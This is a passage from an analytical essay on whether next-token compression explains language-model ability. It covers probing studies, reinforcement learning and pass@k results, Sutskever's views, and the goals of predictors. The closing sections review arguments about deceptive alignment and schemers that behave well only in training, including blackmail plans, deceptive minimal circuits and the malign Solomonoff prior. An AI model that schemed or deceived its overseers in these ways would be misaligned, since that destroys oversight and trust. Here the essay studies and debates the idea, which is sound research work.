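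The researchers replaced the bins with exact coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. On a simpler set of orbits, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the ellipse's size and shape from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately.

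The network with the longer context predicted future positions better, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. The better predictor in this case therefore had the less fundamental description. The network that represented force also benefited from its designers' knowledge that two successive positions are enough to apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use a quantity to learn a new task, which is harder than showing that the quantity can be read from the network's internal activity.

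Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what a predictor may learn instead. They trained networks on lists of moves, then trained them further to reproduce the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In other tests, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

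Confusing two such boards should eventually increase a model's loss, since they can lead to different legal moves later. Riechers and colleagues point out that a predictor that carries a summary forward from step to step must keep them distinct to predict well. But a transformer can look back over the whole list of moves at every step, so it may never need a complete representation of the board. This would fit another of Vafa and colleagues' results, from a task where networks tracked a position on a short line. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a recurrent network scored 0.78 for treating equivalent histories alike, and a transformer scored 0.48.

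### Whether a preference for simple solutions rescues the argument

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that most of these failures are contrived. Training favours simple solutions, and a model that follows a rule everywhere is simpler than one that follows it except on certain prompts. Reizinger and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They also cite evidence that even untrained networks tend to produce outputs with low Kolmogorov complexity.

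In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) develop the reply into a theory of how a rational predictor should treat impossible prompts. They propose, drawing on Solomonoff's predictor, that a rational predictor should extend the simplest rules consistent with its training data. This ideal can't be computed, but they found similar behavior in a transformer trained on the language of a's and b's. The transformer first learned to produce strings that obeyed the easier of the two rules, and only later learned to produce just those that obeyed both.

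They also found that different types of network favour different rules. In one of their languages, every string starts with a "b" and contains an even number of a's. The impossible prompts start with an "a", which breaks the first rule, but a model can still follow the second by making the number of a's even.

| Network | Test loss | Even number of a's, valid prompts | Even number of a's, impossible prompts |
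|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
| Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer) | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 50% |

The transformer did no better than guessing, although its loss was nearly the same as the LSTM's. Its results also varied widely among the five training runs. But the transformer was the best at extending the rules of languages made of nested brackets, or of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. What counts as simple therefore depends on the network, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

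Whether the compression argument favors the simpler of two models with equal loss depends on which code length it uses. If it uses total description length, it does favor the simpler model, because the total includes the bits needed to describe the model itself. Suppose two models have the same loss, but one has an exception that makes it break a rule on certain prompts. If the exception takes 200 bits to describe, that model's total description is 200 bits longer, so Solomonoff's formula gives it 2²⁰⁰ times less weight.

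Even then, preferring short descriptions excludes perverse models but doesn't guarantee the behaviour people want. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary training program is the shortest of the three because the other two need instructions for generating the extra data. A preference for short programs would therefore rule out both the model that always broke the rule and the one that followed it 83% of the time.

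Two models with equal loss compress the text equally well, so an argument that uses loss alone, as Pachocki's does, can't explain why one of them is more capable. The explanation has to come from the inductive biases of the network and the training method. This replaces the original argument with another, which needs separate evidence that these biases favour short descriptions. Flatness is a promising candidate, because a weight that can vary by 0.1 without affecting the loss, instead of by 0.01, can be stored with one fewer decimal digit, which saves about 3.3 bits.

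Hong Liu and colleagues prove that flatness has the desired effect in one very simple case. A one-layer transformer must fill in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do so by counting the brackets or by memorising strings using random features. Both methods achieve the minimum loss, but the flattest solution uses counting. With enough examples, that solution can almost certainly also learn to measure the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets, including ones that could never occur in pretraining.

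The simplest description of narrow data can also be the wrong one for other purposes, as Kepler's ellipses are for predicting forces. The compression argument is easier to defend here because pretraining data are broad. If a corpus covered tides, falling objects and comets deflected by Jupiter as well as orbits, one law of gravity would describe it more briefly than a separate rule for each. Similarly, one procedure for addition can work for both exam papers and shop receipts. The networks in both orbit studies were trained only on orbits, so neither study tests this defense.

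### Whether low loss is necessary

A finished model can be capable without having low loss. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Models trained this way are generally better at complex tasks and long answers. Yet these versions had consistently higher perplexity than the base models on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, recent news and scientific papers. They were also worse at predicting conversations with chat assistants, even though such conversations resemble their own training data.

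Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The post-trained models still predicted this text less well, so the lost ability was not easy to recover. They were also worse at ranking possible continuations by likelihood in a version of Claude Shannon's guessing game, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their weaker predictions.

Li and colleagues think that the post-trained models lost some predictive ability but gained the ability to plan as a result. When writing its own text, a post-trained model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's answers to a prompt. These fixed phrases seem to act as an outline, with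 more varied text in between.

Li and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between predicting and acting is fundamental. A model has to make its own future actions predictable to write a long, coherent answer or pursue a goal, but to predict arbitrary documents it has to remain uncertain wherever the text could continue in several ways. If so, capable agents may always be poor compressors of web text, and a general system might need separate models for predicting and acting.

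None of this shows that a capable model can do without a good base model, because all of Li and colleagues' post-trained models started from one. Their experiments also suggest that post-training selects from what the base model has already learned, since the base model's internal activity predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's activity predicted the base model's text. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without predicting any human text, so next-token pretraining isn't necessary for every kind of ability. Whether broad ability in language requires it is still an open question, since finding out would mean building a comparable model without it.

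## What prediction training does and does not teach about reasoning

Premise 5 of the compression argument holds that the ability a model gains from prediction extends to reasoning and to unfamiliar situations. The best-known example for reasoning is Ilya Sutskever's detective story, in which a model can reliably predict the murderer's name on the last page only by solving the case. He used it in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), and concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

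### What working it out is worth

Reasoning can reduce the number of bits needed to encode a text. Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 2,936 =" followed by the answer, 14,142,712. A model that can estimate the first two digits and work out that the last is 2 must still encode the other five at about 3.3 bits each, or about 17 bits in all. A model that can multiply needs almost no bits for the answer. Similarly, the next line of a proof takes fewer bits to encode for a reader who has followed the argument than for one who has not.

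But simpler methods can capture part of the saving. A model that assigns equal probability to eight suspects needs three bits to encode the murderer's name. If the author makes the most helpful character guilty in half of the books, a model that has learned only this habit needs 2.4 bits on average, without using any clues. Deduction can then save only those 2.4 bits. The incentive to learn deduction is strong only because the same skill helps with other text. For example, keeping track of who knows what also helps to predict dialogue, news reports and court judgments.

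Sutskever was more cautious when Huang asked whether predicting the murderer's name amounts to reasoning. He said reasoning was not a well-defined concept, that networks were not yet as good at it as at some other things, and that asking them to "think out loud" had proved extremely effective.

### Steps that the text leaves out

Thinking out loud helps because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. In the detective story this may not matter much, since the network can narrow down the suspects as it reads. But in "4,817 × 2,936 = 14,142,712" nothing comes between the question and the answer, so the network has to do most of the multiplication in a single pass through its layers. (CompressARC, by contrast, spends about 20 minutes searching for the rule behind each puzzle.)

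Much of what people write omits the reasoning that produced it. Answer keys leave out the working, and published proofs leave out the failed attempts. If a network can't compute the answer in one forward pass, it predicts best by spreading its probability over plausible answers. More training on such text improves these guesses without improving the network's ability to calculate the answer.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that the picture changes completely when the text includes the steps. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate that function. A linear predictor gives each possible next token a score, which is a weighted sum of numbers representing the earlier tokens, and picks the token with the highest score.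 It is far simpler than a transformer. The proof goes as follows:

1. Any efficient computation can take the form of a circuit of simple gates. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the running time.
2. Write the output of each gate as one token. Every token is then a simple function of earlier tokens, which a linear predictor can compute.
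3. Linear rules are easy to learn from examples that show both the inputs and the correct output, and this text shows both at every step. To get all *T* steps right with probability 1 − ε, it is enough for the error rate at each step to be at most ε/*T*.

The smallest example is the function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. No single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it, but two in sequence can if the text records the first result as an intermediate token. The first checks whether both bits are 1, which is the case when their sum is at least 1.5. The second adds the two bits and subtracts twice the recorded bit, and XOR is 1 when the result is at least 0.5.

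Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its length complexity. One task in the paper is parity, which means determining whether the sum of a hidden subset of *n* bits is odd. Methods based on gradient descent need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ if they learn only from inputs and answers. A linear predictor can learn parity efficiently with intermediate tokens, and the number it needs grows only like the logarithm of *n*. A more powerful predictor can use fewer intermediate tokens for some tasks, but each one is then harder to learn to predict.

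Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out every step of the method. It got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time. The comparison favours the small network, because it was trained only on multiplication and had special tokens for pairs of digits to multiply. Still, the result shows that a simple predictor can learn a multi-step calculation when its training text includes the steps.

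The theorem establishes only that suitable training text exists. In the proof, that text comes from running the target computation and recording every step, so someone must already have a program for the task. The web contains many worked sums, proofs and debugging sessions, but nobody has recorded all the steps by which a scientist reaches a theory. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a great deal of reasoning in principle, but how much it teaches in practice depends on how often people write out their steps.

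### A plan that training does not find

Next-token training may fail to find a short method for solving a task, even when the network can learn each part of the method. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 5, the goal is 9, and the two paths are 5→2→7→9 and 5→8→4→3. The model receives the links between neighbouring points in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and must output "5, 2, 7, 9".

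The task is easy if you work backwards from 9. The only link into 9 comes from 7, and the only link into 7 comes from 2, which is linked to the start. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must work all this out before it writes the first step.

Next-token training supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position, a method known as teacher forcing. This makes a shortcut available:

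| Token to predict | Correct tokens supplied | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Trace the path back from 9 |
| 7 | 5, 2 | Find the link that starts at 2 |
| 9 | 5, 2, 7 | Find the link that starts at 7 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens. Only the first step still requires tracing the path back, and training on that one token doesn't reward the network for getting part of the method right. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five stages, the network has to find the one correct sequence among 100,000.

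They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba network, each on 200,000 of these problems. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new problems of exactly the same kind they did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, for example, they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

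Two changes to the training helped. In one, the networks wrote the path backwards, so each step needed only a simple look-up. Accuracy rose sharply, even for networks trained from scratch. In the other, the researchers replaced the supplied answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the list of links. The networks usually failed to learn this at all. But on some of the easier problems they solved new cases too, and learned the end of the path before the beginning, as one would expect if they were working backwards.

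The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put forward an older objection to next-token prediction, which is that small errors accumulate. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a system could fix this by checking its work and backtracking if the model's predictions are usually right. In the path-finding task they aren't, because the model guesses the first step.

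For the compression argument, this is a failure of premise 3, not of the training objective. The ideal compressor would find the backward method and need almost no bits to encode the answers, whereas the trained networks need log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for each new problem with five paths. The shortcut kept the search from finding a short, fast program that was available.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects stories, because an author may need to decide on the backstory that resolves a conflict before writing the conflict. They conjecture that a model learns to deduce each resolution from the text before it, but not to plan one in advance. If they are right, a model could learn to identify the murderer at the end of a mystery without learning to plant the clues.

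### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the missing steps itself. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training probably explains most of o3's lead over GPT-4o, which has almost the same loss. The compression argument can still explain part of that lead if reinforcement learning mainly draws out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining.

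To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@k with a high *k* therefore includes problems the model solves only occasionally, while *k* = 1 measures what it does reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement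 learning raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probabilities to solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests it could easily have produced them itself, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its success rate for every number of attempts tested. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more reliable but does not create new reasoning.

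Chen, Zheng and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, so it is almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

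They also found that the overall decline hid some gains. A number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost a larger number that it could solve before. They then designed a selective method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. These are the pass@256 scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Selective method |
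|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The selective method prevents the decline, but it clearly beats the base model only on the AIME 2025 competition, where it gains three problems out of 30. All the results come from one seven-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems. Chen and colleagues have shown that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, but their evidence that it learned much is weaker.

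A controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), reported in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, gives a clearer idea of when reinforcement learning helps. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. (This is Xiang Yue, who did not take part in the study by Yue and colleagues.)

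On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. But when they used problems with 11 to 14 operations for the reinforcement learning, pass@128 rose both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains reached 42%. They did not get these benefits by training on problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

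Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. So pretraining had to supply the basic pieces but not the long combinations of them.

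Reinforcement learning may be more able to teach new combinations of steps when a model uses tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the original model solved 77 of 100 linked questions, and the trained model solved 81. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. The trained model solved five linked questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

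The contrast with imitation is stronger. Zhai and colleagues trained another model on expert solutions to the same practice questions, and it solved only 73. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model could not, and failed on only one that the imitation model solved. Yue and colleagues found the opposite when they tested an existing model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the quality and variety of the examples probably matter.

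Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 100-step problem about once in five billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 170 attempts, with a 78% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

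*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) studies problems on which every attempt fails, leaving no success to reinforce. A little guidance from a teacher made some of these problems solvable, and reinforcement learning then improved pass@256 more consistently than without guidance. But the guidance adds outside information, so this result doesn't show what a model can discover alone.

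*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". The evidence best supports an intermediate view, in which pretraining supplies the steps and reinforcement learning makes them reliable enough to combine into longer chains. On this view, compression explains an important part of reasoning, but not all of it. All these experiments used far smaller models and less reinforcement learning than the leading laboratories use, so they can't rule out that longer training could produce entirely new methods.

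### Sutskever's later views

Sutskever has become more doubtful about pretraining since his talk on compression. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) reports that on 13 December 2024, at the AI research conference NeurIPS, he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, "because we have but one internet". According to RNZ (2024), he suggested that AI could generate new data, or that models could evaluate several answers before choosing one.

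A limited supply of text doesn't contradict the compression argument. Any fixed body of text has a shortest description, and a model that compressed the text nearly that far would have little left to learn from it. AI laboratories do not seem to have reached that point, since the loss of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before Sutskever's prediction.

In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. As an example, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

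Sutskever suspects that reinforcement learning is partly to blame, because developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that pretraining might have the same weakness, since it could amount to 10,000 hours of practice at everything, with so much data that a model seldom has to generalise far. Sutskever did not reject this, and said it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data.

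People learn from much less data than models do. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, whereas a model may train on ten trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many. Evolution could have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have helped much. Sutskever therefore concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

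A better way of learning would also shorten the code for the training text, as it did for the fast learner in the earlier table. The compression argument therefore gives a reason to value what Sutskever finds missing. His criticism does undermine the assumption that current training is already close to the ideal.

### Measuring whole agents as compressors

Many current systems reason with the help of search engines, programs that check their answers, and repeated attempts. The base model's loss does not reflect these aids. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring the whole system in bits.

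In their scheme, a sender knows the correct result for a task, and a receiver has the task description and an agent with its tools. The sender transmits the shortest message it can find that lets the receiver's system produce an acceptable result. A more capable system needs a shorter message. To find the value of a tool, Qin and Zhang compare the average message length with and without it. For instance, if an answer takes 40 bits without a search engine and 5 bits with one, the search engine is worth 35 bits.

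The result doesn't always have to match the original exactly. A new protein sequence, for example, may only need to pass the same functional tests. When many results would be acceptable, the sender can run the system with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, until one run succeeds, and then send that seed. With 256 possible seeds, this takes eight bits, plus one to indicate the method. If every run fails, the sender encodes the correct result directly with arithmetic coding.

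Qin and Zhang tested the method on reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents, and stories where only the meaning had to be preserved. Adding components shortened the messages in all five settings. The measure can distinguish between two systems that almost never succeed at a task, since one may need far fewer bits of help than the other. The experiments were small, and Qin and Zhang present them as exploratory.

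Bits could also measure the effect of reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, identifying a successful attempt takes about eight bits. If training raises the success rate to one in two, identifying a success takes about one bit. The saving is seven bits, whether we call the result new reasoning or more reliable reasoning. But this calculation assumes a sender who already knows the answer and can recognise a successful attempt. A model working alone has to recognise success without being given the answer, which may be the hardest part of the task.

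This proposal extends the measurement claim, that code length indicates ability, from models to systems. It does not address the explanation claim, that a network acquires general abilities because it has to find a short description of its training data. The length of the message to an agent excludes the size of the model, the tools and any documents the system can search, so a database that contains the answer can shorten the message almost to nothing even if no part of the system has learned anything. A short message can therefore result from a good search engine just as well as from general abilities.

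## What compression implies about a model's goals

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, predicts by compression, but its goal comes from a reward that someone else has to specify. Pretraining specifies no such goal for a base model. To predict a trial transcript, the model has to continue the prosecutor's speech as someone seeking a conviction would, and the defence lawyer's reply as someone seeking an acquittal would. A low loss on transcripts shows that the model can represent both aims, but not whether it has any aim itself or what it would pursue if a developer gave it tools and let it act.

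A model's training objective, the aims of the people it can predict and its own aims are separate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People design bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a cap doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that give a low loss. The network it produces may or may not be one.

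Even if the network is an optimiser, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about many other things, and some decide not to have children. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of their next sensory input.

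### Simulators and predictors

In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus called networks trained on prediction "simulators" and compared them to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the exam grades only the student. Similarly, a network can continue a story about a detective and a murderer with opposite goals without sharing the goals of either. On this view, goals belong to the characters, who can disappear when the scene changes.

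The main argument for this view is that a network can't lower its pretraining loss by steering the text towards easier passages, because the next token comes from a real document whatever the network predicted. An agent that wanted to predict accurately might try to make the world more predictable, or to prevent anyone from switching it off, but pretraining doesn't select for such an agent. A lower loss also doesn't mean that the characters a network simulates pursue their goals more effectively. People in the training text are often confused or inconsistent, and a better predictor reproduces their failures more faithfully.

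This describes a network that has learned the training objective perfectly. A real network could match that network on ordinary text but behave differently on unusual prompts, because of the non-identifiability discussed earlier. janus recognised this as an open question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects the label "simulator". He starts from the difference between producing text and predicting it. Someone can make up four nonsense words, the last of them "mongo", without any skill. But a predictor would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give "mongo" a probability of 20% in advance, and so encode it in 2.3 bits. Other text is hard to predict because it reports the results of experiments, or because its author spent days on it.

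Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes. She has to work out which mistakes the character would make, but she doesn't have to be prone to them herself. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if a network ended up thinking the way humans do.

Some readers objected to the comparison because people don't perform their own tasks perfectly either. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that a system with human-level ability could still improve at the prediction task. Another commenter pointed out that the essay establishes what the training task is, but not what kind of system the training produces.

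Janus and Yudkowsky both distinguish the network from its characters, but they disagree about what produces the characters. Janus sees no need to suppose that an actor with its own preferences is behind them. Yudkowsky expects prediction to require a capable mind, perhaps one very unlike ours. Measuring the loss can't show which account is right, because the loss depends only on the predictions.

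### From compact policies to learned objectives

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that compression does affect goals. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some tasks are so varied that doing them well takes a complicated policy.
2. Training favours compact solutions. A network has limited capacity, developers may penalise complexity, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty.
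3. Search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, because the network stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves.
4. A search needs an objective, and training may settle on any objective that gives good results on the training data.

A maze illustrates the third step. A list of turns through a maze with 10,000 junctions takes 10,000 bits, at one bit per turn. A program that can solve any maze might take 2,000 bits. If the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze could produce the general program.

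If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that looks for doors behaves exactly like one that looks for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will skilfully navigate to one of those objects instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and there are *N* situations that each need their own policy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits, and the rest are divided among the situations. Each situation then gets

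(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose that adding one bit of search to a model uses up 100 bits of training that would otherwise be divided evenly among the situations it handles. With 10 situations, each loses 10 bits and gains only one. With 1,000, each loses a tenth of a bit and still gains one, so adding search helps overall. Pretraining text is among the most varied of datasets, so it is closer to the second case.

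Training on text might also lead a model to learn search, because people wrote most of the text and people often pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can reason about how people choose could use the same mechanism to make its own choices. But a model can also represent a chess player's search for a winning move without using that search to control its own behavior, as in janus's account.

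The argument is weaker for pretrained transformers than for an ideal search over short programs. A program can repeat a few lines of code thousands of times, but a transformer has to fit every step of a search into the fixed number of layers it has for each prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search. They also note that gradient descent has to reach the search procedure through small improvements, and half a search procedure may be useless. The path-finding networks in the previous section failed to learn to work backwards, which shows that training can miss a compact method.

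These obstacles may shrink when a model can write out its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more likely if a system can store intermediate results and return to them. A time penalty may not be a complete safeguard either. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a strong preference for fast programs can produce a deceptive one. The fastest solution to a task might find and run another program, and making that program as fast as possible could take longer than it saved. The program would then have some time to pursue another objective.

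The 2019 paper offers no example of a network that acquired a dangerous objective in this way. It also assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and describes this assumption as needing further work. The argument makes learned objectives more plausible, but it doesn't determine which objective a compact network would have.

### Counting possible goals

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model does well in training only because that serves some other goal. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls such models schemers. One argument for expecting schemers is that many different goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If more goals lead to scheming, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

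Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They use the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It did so even though about 10 to the power of 430 million functions solve those 992 problems and almost all of them are useless on the rest.

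Training can also reach the bad solutions. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on new data. These classifiers got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 98.5% accuracy, even though many bad solutions were nearby.

This is a convincing objection to counting every solution equally. But one commenter on the essay replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simple solutions. Suppose a description has room for 60 bits and a solution needs only 50. The remaining ten bits can be set in 1,024 ways, so the solution gets counted 1,024 times. This way of counting can explain why networks learn addition, and it could still favour a simple goal that nobody wanted over a complicated one the developers intended.

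The question is then which goals are simple for a trained network, and how much training data it takes to rule out the wrong ones. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

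This result is encouraging, since the agent could have learned some other odd rule that fit the new examples. But it may not apply to schemers. If a model understood its training well enough to behave strategically, it could give the right answers in pursuit of almost any goal, and the extra examples would no longer separate good goals from bad ones. The agent in the video game was far too limited to behave strategically.

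Belrose and Pope also doubt that an objective inside a system would determine what the whole system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets many plans from a language model, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. If it considered enough plans, it might choose one in which the staff kept cleaning the operating room and never operated. They think it would be unlikely to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because its risk estimator learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give blackmail an especially low estimate.

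The example shows that a system with an internal objective need not pursue it in clever or far-reaching ways. It is less reassuring about safety, because patients would still suffer if the hospital never operated. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. They give some positive evidence, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to react sharply to subtle signs that nobody is watching. But most of their case consists of objections to arguments for scheming, and even if those arguments fail, that doesn't by itself make scheming this unlikely.

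### Agents inside the universal prior

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a stranger argument, which applies to Solomonoff's predictor itself. The weights that this predictor gives to programs are also known as the universal prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The predictor penalises programs for their length but not for their running time. A short program can therefore run for trillions of years at no cost.
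2. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them.
3. Those beings might discover that other universes contain people who rely on Solomonoff's predictor, and might want to influence their decisions.
4. They could work out which part of their own universe the program reads as its output, and arrange for that output to match what the people observe. Their program would then gain weight as a good predictor.
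5. When an important decision came up, they could change the output to influence it.

Xu's estimates suggest that such a program could be short. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which cells of a grid are "alive" at each step, and they can produce very complex patterns. Xu estimates that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and instructions for reading the output might take 16 bytes, and puts the reasonable range for a universe with intelligent beings at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Describing the circumstances of one important decision might take a million bytes. Any program that predicts those circumstances has to supply that information somehow, so the simulated universe only needs to be simpler than the alternatives.

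Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then start to deceive without containing an instruction to switch. The program only has to specify the universe in which the beings evolve, and the beings decide to deceive on their own. Xu offers this in reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays honest.

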